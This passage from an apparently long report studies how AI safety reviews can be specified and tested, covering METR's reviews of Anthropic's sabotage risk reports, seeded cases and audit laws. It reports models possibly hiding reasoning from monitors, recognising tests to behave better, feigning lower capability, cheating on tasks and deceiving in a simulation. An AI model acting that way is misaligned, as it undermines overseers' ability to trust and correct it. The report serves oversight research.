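|---|---|---|
| Without a counter-argument | 60% | 20% |
| With one, if reviewers only become more cautious | 75% | 35% |
| With one, if reviewers discriminate better | 75% | 20% |

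Like the checklist experiment, which included only a fraudulent company, an experiment that used only dangerous models could not show whether reviewers had become better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones or only more cautious. If they had only become more cautious, changing the default rule would have had much the same effect with less effort. Koonce's auditors became less likely to accept a plausible but wrong explanation, but that alone does not show whether they would also have become less likely to accept a correct one.

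### Looking for the fact that proves you wrong

A more demanding instruction is to look for evidence that would refute one's view. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on 293 current and future German police officers, using a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man.

The officers read material that cast suspicion on the man. They then received new evidence that he would have had at most seven minutes to find the two victims, commit the crime and flee. Half had to list how this evidence supported their earlier answer, and the other half how it contradicted that answer. Separately, half the officers had started by naming a suspect, and the rest by reconstructing what might have happened.

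Neither instruction changed how guilty the officers thought the man was. But officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove a theory wrong, and those who had focused on the evidence proposed more steps based on evidence. A counter-argument might therefore improve an investigation before it changes anyone's verdict, if someone carries out the extra steps.

The instruction may have shown no effect on judgments of guilt because there was little bias to remove. In a pilot study, people who read only the initial material rated the man's guilt at 51 out of 100 and an unknown perpetrator's at 41, a difference too small to be clear evidence of bias. The officers also averaged only about three years of practical experience.

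Earlier results are mixed too. Lenz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to refute their own theory became less biased, while those who only generated alternatives did not. In another experiment, instructions to refute a decision made people consider more of the evidence in a defendant's favour but did not change their view of the defendant's guilt. One researcher found that considering alternative scenarios reduced bias, but a later study he co-wrote did not replicate the result.

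Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses and evidence, marks where they are inconsistent, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the technique reduced bias only among people without professional experience in intelligence analysis.

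*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the technique with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final judgments. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts. A developer might therefore gain more from collecting several independent estimates than from having one reviewer fill in a grid, though only if reviewers can express their judgments as probabilities.

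In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence more than other ways of criticising the plan, such as listing its pros and cons. But the experiment did not test whether their confidence in the plan was justified. A loss of confidence is probably healthy for a team that has talked itself into certainty, but it would not show which of two plans is better.

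### Assigned and sincere dissent

Having a second person raise the objections avoids one weakness of self-criticism, which is that reviewers choose the objections to their own verdicts. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate criticise a recommendation than after receiving an expert's recommendation alone. Presenting a complete opposing plan did not have the same clear advantage, so an objector may be useful without proposing a different verdict.

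Sincere dissent seems to help even more than an assigned counter-argument. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. Even an advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position did worse, so the problem seems to be the role itself. Colleagues can treat an assigned objection as a performance rather than consider it.

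These groups solved laboratory problems, whose solutions are easier to judge than safety verdicts. Both results still fit the experience of the Dutch police, who introduced devil's advocates after the wrongful murder conviction. An investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence supports the team's theories and whether the team had good reasons for rejecting others. Lenz and colleagues report some evidence that this encourages critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team leader is to criticism.

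An organisation can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can find out whether anyone already does by collecting written verdicts from staff before they hear the leadership's view. It could then ask those who disagree to write the counter-argument. Anthropic did the reverse with its staff survey when it asked the five people with the most worrying answers to clarify them. Asking dissenters to write the counter-argument would have given the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch a formal part in the decision, though their managers could still have overruled them.

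Reviewers also need relevant knowledge to raise objections. In a dissertation on audit reviewers with specialist knowledge of financial services, Ballou found that an aid that helped them recall relevant knowledge reduced the risk that they would wrongly accept a client's innocent explanation. For a safety review, such an aid might be a list of past cases in which a reassuring test result turned out to be wrong.

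### Keeping the doubts in the file

Safety engineers have developed a way to record objections alongside the arguments they attack. They call a reason to doubt an argument a "defeater", a term borrowed from philosophy. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack. For example, a developer might claim that untrained people cannot complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with only its model's help, based on a test in which none of 20 volunteers succeeded.

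| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A volunteer in another laboratory succeeded |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers gave the model poor instructions |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The volunteers had three days, but an attacker could take months |

In eliminative argumentation, people become more confident in a claim as they rule out reasons to doubt it. Extra favourable evidence counts for little if it does not rule out any of those reasons. For example, if volunteers may have failed a task because the instructions were poor, seeing twenty more fail with the same instructions would not remove that doubt.

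Suppose the developer now tries to answer each doubt. It asks other laboratories and finds no volunteer who succeeded. To answer the doubt about the instructions, it has specialists write better ones and recruits 20 new volunteers. Before the trial, it commits to changing its verdict to "reached" if even one volunteer succeeds without an expert.

This rule has a precision that anyone can calculate. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that the trial shows at least one success is

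1 − (1 − *p*)^20

which is about 99% when *p* is 20%, but only 64% when *p* is 5%. So the trial would almost certainly reveal a success rate of one in five, and would miss a rate of one in twenty more than a third of the time. The verdict is still in words, but on this one doubt the developer can state how large an error it would catch.

If a volunteer succeeds, the verdict changes. If nobody does, the developer can mark the doubt as answered, within those limits. The doubt about time remains, because the developer can't run a months-long trial before the release. It goes into the file as a residual doubt, and the default rule decides the verdict. If the verdict of "not reached" stands, the next reviewer can see that it depends on attackers gaining little from extra time.

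Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, which would be two out of three here. Adding easy doubts inflates this score. If the developer also raised and dismissed seven trivial objections, the score would rise to nine out of ten, even though the doubt about time would still be unresolved.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set a stricter standard in *Assurance 2.0*. An argument must be "indefeasible", meaning its assessors are confident that no credible new information would overturn it. Assessors must search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and judge whether the risk left by any remaining doubt is acceptable. This prevents a good average from hiding a serious doubt. Few claims about advanced AI could meet this standard at present, because a new way of prompting a model can reveal an ability that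 earlier tests missed.

### Objections to the 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models will commit sabotage, which it defines as acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first was a pilot report about Claude Opus 4. In the October 2025 version of that report, the company concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

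After each of its three main claims, Anthropic (2025) asked whether deliberate deception by the model could have distorted the evidence, and each time answered that this was very unlikely. For example, it claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. To hide a deceptive motive, the company argued, the model would have to plan the concealment without writing any of that planning in the reasoning text it produces before answering.

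METR, the nonprofit that also reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, did not accept this answer. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that a model might not need to plan. Training could have taught it to habitually leave such thoughts out of its reasoning text, especially if it penalised harmful reasoning.

METR had asked about that kind of training in a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure on the reasoning text was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes a passage from the report in which Anthropic admits to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions.

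The people drafting the report could have argued against themselves without discovering this, because they were mistaken about a fact. METR's question revealed the mistake because someone had to check the fact to answer it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says the exercise also supported changes to how the company trains its models.

The verdict did not change. METR still regarded hidden reasoning as a significant issue, but considered it unlikely to lead to serious sabotage because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had shown no sign of it. In safety engineering terms, this was a residual doubt whose risk the reviewers judged acceptable.

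Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several drafts:

| METR's grade | Earlier draft of the review | Published review |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 6 | 3 |
| Minor issues | 17 | 9 |

The fall does not mean that Anthropic resolved exactly 11 objections, because some objections in the final review were new. It is also weak evidence about the verdict, because METR defined a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. METR reserved the grade "critical" for objections likely to change that conclusion, and gave it to none.

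Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find faults in the company's safety arguments, wrote a separate review. Its role is close to a devil's advocate's, except that it is permanent and the team's members may well believe their own criticisms. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the report's framing but agreed with its conclusion. The report's authors did not accept every concern in the two reviews. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

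Anthropic's researchers changed their argument before the reviewers saw it. They had hoped to make three largely independent cases: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Bowman explains that none of these was strong enough alone. The researchers instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and argued separately that each was unlikely. This gave reviewers more specific claims to attack, and METR went through all nine.

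METR also looked for sincere dissent inside Anthropic. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of employees breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by publication, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. One interview and an absence of complaints are weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

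### Two reviews in early 2026

Anthropic's second sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the 11 February version, and Anthropic revised its report in response. METR then reviewed the 3 March version and dropped two significant and six minor issues.

One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, although METR thought earlier stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly described which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in claims that a test could disprove. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of the report's four main claims, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

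Only METR's rating changed, and it moved towards Anthropic's. Both Anthropic and METR described the overall risk as "very low but not negligible" before and after the revision. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

METR could be uncertain about a main claim and still accept the conclusion because the conclusion had other support. Some of that support came from outside the report. METR said it was more confident because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But neither organisation specified how many of the four claims could fail before the verdict had to change.

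A few objections disappeared because of information that Anthropic gave METR privately, so the public cannot check the reasons. The information did not always reassure METR. Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

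Publishing both reviews was a good decision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. A reader with only the later review would see a better argument and might overestimate how well Anthropic's own process had found faults.

Every reviewer agreed with the verdict each time. If the risk really was very low, good objections should have left the verdict unchanged, so this agreement does not prove that the objections made no difference. We also cannot tell from these reviews what would have happened with a more dangerous model. The pilot was an especially weak test because no decision under Anthropic's policy depended on it.

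Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models only in August 2026, after the incidents in its security tests. METR had warned in February that Anthropic's tests might have missed misaligned behaviour. The warning was reasonable, but it included no finding that should raise the rating.

### Precision and ritual

A counter-argument adds precision when it includes a fact that would change the verdict. In its 2026 reviews, METR pointed out that part of Anthropic's case would be much weaker if another major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had listed the absence of such use as a condition in 2025 but left it out in 2026. Anyone who learns that another developer has adopted Claude now knows which conclusion to reconsider. METR still listed the omission as a significant issue in March.

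In other objections, reviewers ask the developer to supply the missing fact. METR noted that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that it had dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 had cheated on some of METR's tasks and behaved deceptively in a simulated business. Anthropic could treat each example as too minor to matter, and without a limit nobody could say when this would stop being reasonable. In the 2025 review, METR had asked more broadly that Anthropic identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently.

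Such a fact is easier to name when the threshold contains a number, as METR later found when it reviewed Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had accelerated its research. If the threshold is in words, the objector has to describe an event or a test result instead.

One way to recognise a ritual objection is to check whether it would fit equally well in a report on a different model. "The tests may not capture everything the model can do" applies to both a harmless model and a catastrophic one, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart. It can still be true, and it may justify a more cautious default rule. But a developer that copies it into every report, followed by the same reassuring paragraph, has not made any of its verdicts more precise. An objection such as "This model solved the task when we let it run ten times longer" is more useful because it applies only to some models and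 a reviewer can check it.

An objection can also become a ritual if whoever wrote the verdict decides whether the objection has been answered. Edwards and Smith's results suggest that the answer will usually seem good enough to them. In the pilot, Anthropic argued that pretending to be less capable would not serve most of a misaligned model's purposes. METR disagreed, since such a model might want to avoid attention until it had a better opportunity. Anthropic kept its answer, but readers could see that METR had not accepted it. A file with only the objection and the reply would not have shown this.

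Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the sabotage report on it in October, after about six months of work. METR's questions could improve the report and the training of later models, but METR received the first full draft on 20 August, when people had already been using Opus 4 for three months.

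## How can a qualitative safety review be specified and tested?

METR's questions about Claude Opus 4 came too late to affect its release. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before testing begins, what the reviewers will claim, what evidence they need and what would change the verdict. An internal auditor, an employee who checks whether the company's controls work, can then test the review against that specification.

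### A complete specification

Suppose that an invented developer called Larch has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" someone with a science degree but no laboratory training to make a known biological weapon. Larch can't safely test this directly, so its specialists choose four harmless laboratory procedures that are about as hard as the most difficult steps in making such a weapon. Before testing its new model, Larch writes this specification for the verdict "no threshold reached":

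| Part | What Larch writes |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | With eight weeks' help from the model, with its safeguards switched off, fewer than 1 in 10 such people could complete any of the four procedures |
| Minimum evidence | A trial of the final version with 30 volunteers; a second group of 30 with web search only; 200 hours of specialist work on prompts and tools; written opinions from two outside biologists |
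| Findings that reverse the verdict | A volunteer using the model completes a procedure without an expert's correction, or both biologists conclude that the volunteers failed for reasons an attacker could easily fix |
| Default rule | The verdict is "reached" if any evidence is missing, if the two reviewers' separate verdicts differ, or if someone with web search alone completes a procedure, which would mean it was too easy |
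| Trigger for escalation | A volunteer gets more than halfway through a procedure, one biologist objects, or the model shows signs of recognising the test. The release then waits for the board's safety committee |
| Counter-argument to answer | "The volunteers were still improving when the trial ended, and an attacker could take a year." An employee who doubts the verdict writes this up and may reply to the answer |
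| Expiry date | 90 days after signing, or as soon as Larch retrains the model, gives it new tools or learns of a prompting method that raises its scores |

Thirty volunteers are enough to test whether the success rate is below 1 in 10. If one person in ten could complete a procedure, the chance that none of the 30 would do so is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%, so a trial with no successes is good evidence that the rate is lower. With ten volunteers, that chance would be 35%, and Larch would have to make a weaker claim. Larch still has to use judgment to choose the rate, the eight weeks and the procedures, but it does so before anyone knows which choices would let it release the model.

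The usual alternative is a single sentence: "I have reviewed the evaluation results and am satisfied that no threshold has been reached." Suppose one volunteer finishes a procedure in the seventh week, after the model has helped her correct a mistake. Under the specification, the verdict is "reached". An executive who signs the one-sentence statement instead could dismiss her as a lucky exception, and nobody could show that this broke a rule. The statement also has no expiry date, so Larch could still rely on it a year later, when the model has web access and a laboratory-planning tool.

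Finance departments have the same problem with vague descriptions. An article in CFO magazine criticises a typical description, in which the finance chief "reviews the various schedules and signs off on the control package", because it does not explain what the finance chief does. The improved version names the document under review and the colleagues to consult. It requires the finance chief to challenge any assumption that could change the conclusion, and to sign only after the controller has resolved every question. The article also recommends checking that reviewers can form their own expectation of the result. Before seeing the data, Larch's reviewers could write down how far they expect the volunteers to get.

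Some of Larch's criteria remain vague. Two biologists might disagree about what an attacker could "easily" fix, and two reviewers might disagree about what counts as a sign that the model recognised a test. Larch could try to define these, but finance staff told Fogarty and colleagues that detailed records of subjective judgments only lead auditors to ask more questions, which require more records. Some companies invite the auditor to the meeting where managers make the judgment. Larch's auditor could likewise attend the discussion of the counter-argument and see whether anyone takes it seriously, which would be hard to tell from a file.

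The auditor can check some things without an experiment, such as whether Larch dated the specification before the trial and whether the file contains all the minimum evidence. The auditor can also review the log of escalations. If six models in a row have triggered none, they may all have been far from the threshold, or the trigger may be too high. Finding out which requires testing the reviewers.

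### Duplicate reviews

One test is to give the same file to several reviewers who do not confer, and count how often their verdicts differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this method as a "noise audit" in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case.

Kahneman describes the best-known example in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. While advising a large insurance company, he had many of its underwriters, who set policy prices, value the same realistic cases. The executives he asked expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $14,500 and another $25,500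 for the same policy, since the $11,000 gap is 55% of the average of the two quotes.

Like the insurer, an investment firm found that its staff disagreed widely. When it gave its analysts identical data, any two evaluations differed by 44% on average, Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman added that such results surprise organisations, but they often do nothing about them, partly because the results make people look bad. An AI developer might be even less keen to find out that its safety verdicts depend on the reviewer.

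Verdicts in words have no percentage difference, so Larch's auditor would count disagreements instead. A single duplicate review is a weak test. Suppose that 20% of competent reviewers would say "reached" on a certain file and 80% would say "not reached". Two reviewers chosen at random will disagree with probability

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

so a second opinion will fail to reveal the dispute about two times in three. With six reviewers, the chance that all agree falls to about 26%. The auditor should therefore use several reviewers on a few difficult files instead of two reviewers on many easy ones.

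The auditor should also compare the reviewers' reasons. One reviewer might sign "not reached" because no volunteer got past the second step, and another because she thinks attackers would never be patient enough to use the model. They agree on this file but would probably disagree about one in which the volunteers did better.

Duplicate reviews can't expose a mistake that every reviewer makes. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said that pooling the judgments of 12 underwriters would remove the noise but leave the bias, meaning the error they share. Strictly, averaging *n* independent judgments divides the noise by √*n*, so the average of 12 would still have 29% of the noise in a single judgment.

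### Seeded cases

To find shared mistakes, the auditor needs seeded cases, which are prepared files with a known correct verdict. The most informative ones come in pairs that differ in a single fact. Larch's auditor could take the file on an old model, remove its name, and produce pairs like these:

| Fact that differs | First file | Second file | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who corrected the volunteer's mistake | An expert | The model | Not reached / reached |
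| Which version Larch tested | The final one | One from before the last round of training | Not reached / reached, by default |
| The search-only group | Nobody completed a procedure | Two people did | Not reached / reached, by default |
| Tone of the summary | Confident | Worried | Not reached / not reached |

The last pair checks whether reviewers respond to a change that should not matter. Each reviewer should see the two files of a pair weeks apart, mixed with other files, because anyone who reads them together will look for the difference. The auditor should count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are right. Otherwise a reviewer who always says "reached" would appear never to miss a dangerous model.

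Other professions test themselves with planted items. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Ordinary records could not have revealed this failure rate, because screeners can't report items they miss.

Under US regulations, outside bodies test clinical laboratories by sending them samples with known correct results. For most tests, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least 80% right, or 100% for blood groups. Staff who examine cervical smears take a yearly test of ten slides with a pass mark of 90%, but anyone who labels a high-grade lesion or a cancer as normal fails, even if they get the other nine slides right. Larch could likewise fail any reviewer who misses a dangerous model, however well they do on harmless ones.

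### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that a reviewer judges *n* dangerous files and catches them all. The highest true miss rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Dangerous files, all caught | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
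| 299 | 1% |

A reviewer who misses one dangerous model in four would still get a perfect score on ten files about 6% of the time. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 39% for ten files and 15% for thirty.

A laboratory that gets all five samples right in one round could still have an error rate as high as 45%. After three such rounds, the rate could still be as high as 18%. The article in CFO makes the related point, without calculating error rates, that a review can sometimes catch errors of a certain size without always catching them.

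Suppose that Larch gives four verdicts a year and that one model in five has really reached the threshold. Larch would then review a dangerous model about 0.8 times a year. With a miss rate of 26%, it would miss one about every five years, and with a miss rate of 10%, about every 13 years. Larch's board could use these estimates to discuss whether the miss rate is acceptable, given the harm a miss could do.

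Larch cannot estimate the miss rate from its real verdicts. It would take more than 37 years to review 30 dangerous models, and by then it would have replaced its reviewers, its tests and probably its threshold. So it has to use prepared files. If each file takes six hours to read, 30 pairs (60 files) would take each reviewer 360 hours, or nine working weeks. That is a lot for a chief executive, but Larch could spread the work over two years or shorten the files to the parts with the decisive evidence. Several developers could also share a bank of cases and split the work of writing them.

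If three reviewers judge the same ten dangerous files, Larch gets 30 results, but they contain less information than results from 30 separate files would, because a misleading feature in one file can make all three reviewers miss the danger. The files should also differ in where the decisive fact appears. If it is always in the table of volunteers' results, the estimated miss rate applies only to facts in that table.

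### Checking old verdicts against later evidence

Each real verdict is still useful on its own. Fogarty and colleagues recommend giving regular feedback to people who perform management reviews, because it helps them calibrate their later judgments. Larch could provide this feedback by comparing each verdict, after six or twelve months, with what has been learned since.

Suppose that a year after Larch's verdict, specialists using a better prompting method help a volunteer complete one of the procedures with the same model. The auditor should then check the original file. If it shows that another volunteer came close and nobody followed it up, the reviewers missed a warning. If it contains no such sign, the reviewers judged the available evidence reasonably, but Larch had asked for too little of it. More training for the reviewers would help only in the first case. In the second, Larch should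 require more than 200 hours of work on prompts.

Anthropic's revision of its February 2026 rating was a look-back of the second kind, because even a careful reader of the February report could not have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

People who know how things turned out tend to think the signs were obvious. To avoid this, the auditor could give the original file to someone who does not know the outcome and ask for a new verdict. If that person also signs "not reached", it would be unfair to blame the first reviewers.

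A look-back that finds no incidents is weak evidence that a model was safe, because the model could have been capable of helping with a weapon for years before anyone with the motive and the other necessary skills tried to use it. Rerunning the tests on old models with the latest methods is more informative than waiting for incidents. Larch can also retest models it judged to have reached the threshold, which would show whether it had restricted them unnecessarily.

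### Objections to the tests

Experts may disagree about the correct verdict on a seeded case. The organisers of the cervical-smear test therefore use a slide only if at least three pathologists agree on it unanimously, and they confirm abnormal slides with a biopsy. Larch has no equivalent of a biopsy, but its specification settles many cases. For the others, Larch could ask five outside specialists for separate verdicts and keep only the files on which they all agree.

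This solution removes the borderline files on which a review is most likely to go wrong, so the miss rate on the remaining files will probably be too low. Larch can still use the disputed files for duplicate reviews, which need no correct answer, and for revising the specification. If the specialists disagree because they read "without an expert's correction" differently, Larch should rewrite that criterion before the next model's review.

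Prepared files may also be easier than real ones because reviewers expect to find something. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, they missed only 12%. If safety reviewers behave similarly, a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless files could understate their real miss rate by more than half.

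Larch trains only four models a year, so it can't hide 60 invented ones among them the way a hospital can hide 100 extra mammograms among thousands. Its reviewers will know when they are being tested. The auditor should therefore treat the result as an estimate of how well the reviewers can judge a file when they are alert and nothing depends on the answer. If they do badly even then, Larch has a problem, but reviewers who do well might still do worse on a real file a week before a launch.

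Larch can hide tests lower down, where staff who read hundreds of transcripts a week would not notice three planted ones. The auditor could also change one result in the draft data for a real review and see whether anyone questions it, as long as someone outside the review records the change and restores the true figure before anyone signs.

Another advantage of a seeded file over a real one is that it contains the decisive fact, which testers may never discover in practice. To test whether they can discover it, someone has to plant the problem in a model instead of a file. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Four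 teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the experiment shows that a developer can test the people who gather the evidence as well as those who judge it.

Finally, people can game written criteria. Larch's staff know that one unaided success changes the verdict, so they might recruit clumsy volunteers or let an expert step in just before someone finishes. Whoever prepares the seeded cases could also choose easy ones.

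Larch can make this harder. An outside body could recruit the volunteers and write the seeded cases, and the auditor could read a random sample of the attempts in which an expert intervened. Larch could also keep some cases secret until the day of the test. If reviewers pass 95% of the familiar pairs but only 60% of the new ones, they have probably learned the test instead of the skill. These measures don't help if the four procedures are poor stand-ins for making a weapon. The counter-argument is the part of the specification most likely to reveal this problem.

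### What will the new laws ask auditors to conclude?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to give an opinion on its safety controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

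The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Act does not define substantial compliance, and it leaves developers to define their own capability thresholds. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Act does not specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as material.

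Larch's one-sentence sign-off might well pass such an audit. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model. If Larch promised in its framework that an executive would review the results, and an executive did, the auditor could find that Larch had complied.

The assessment of internal controls gives a determined auditor more scope. The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An auditor who took the PCAOB's standards as a model would ask how precise the executive's review is and how Larch knows. But the Act does not name any particular standards, so another auditor could interpret the phrase as requiring only a check that the signature is there.

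The Act may even discourage developers from being specific. If Larch put its 90-day expiry date in its framework and renewed a verdict on day 100, the auditor might have to report a deviation. The same delay would not be a deviation for a competitor that promised to renew its verdicts "regularly". Violations can also lead to civil penalties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A regulator could reduce this problem by asking auditors to comment on whether a developer's criteria are clear enough to check, as the IAASB's sustainability standard does.

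An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. These would have included minimum standards for compliance with state law and more demanding ones for advanced safety. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and both sets of standards, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed their removal.

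The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to verify AI systems. The criteria must cover matters such as expertise and conflicts of interest. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

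From 2029, a companion law will allow only registered auditors to carry out the AI audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that these auditors must give the company a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's requirements. The rules on independence are useful, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient. But the signed statement does not show how large an error the audit would have caught.

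*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can support. The cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
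| 2 (moderate) | The auditor reproduced the developer's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed" | Problems in parts of the company that the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Records of computing power show no undisclosed training runs above "the agreed threshold" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
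| 4 (very high) | Hardware checks confirm that the developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

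The list of what each audit could miss improves on a bare signature because it tells readers how far to trust the conclusion. At level 3, certifications also lapse automatically when the developer makes a material change, much like Larch's expiry date. But the levels measure only how thoroughly the auditor looked, so the criteria must come from elsewhere. In the first example, the auditor must decide what counts as "reliably" and "novel", and in the second, the developer supplies the release gate. An auditor could therefore be highly confident that a developer had followed its release gate, even if no model would ever fail that gate.
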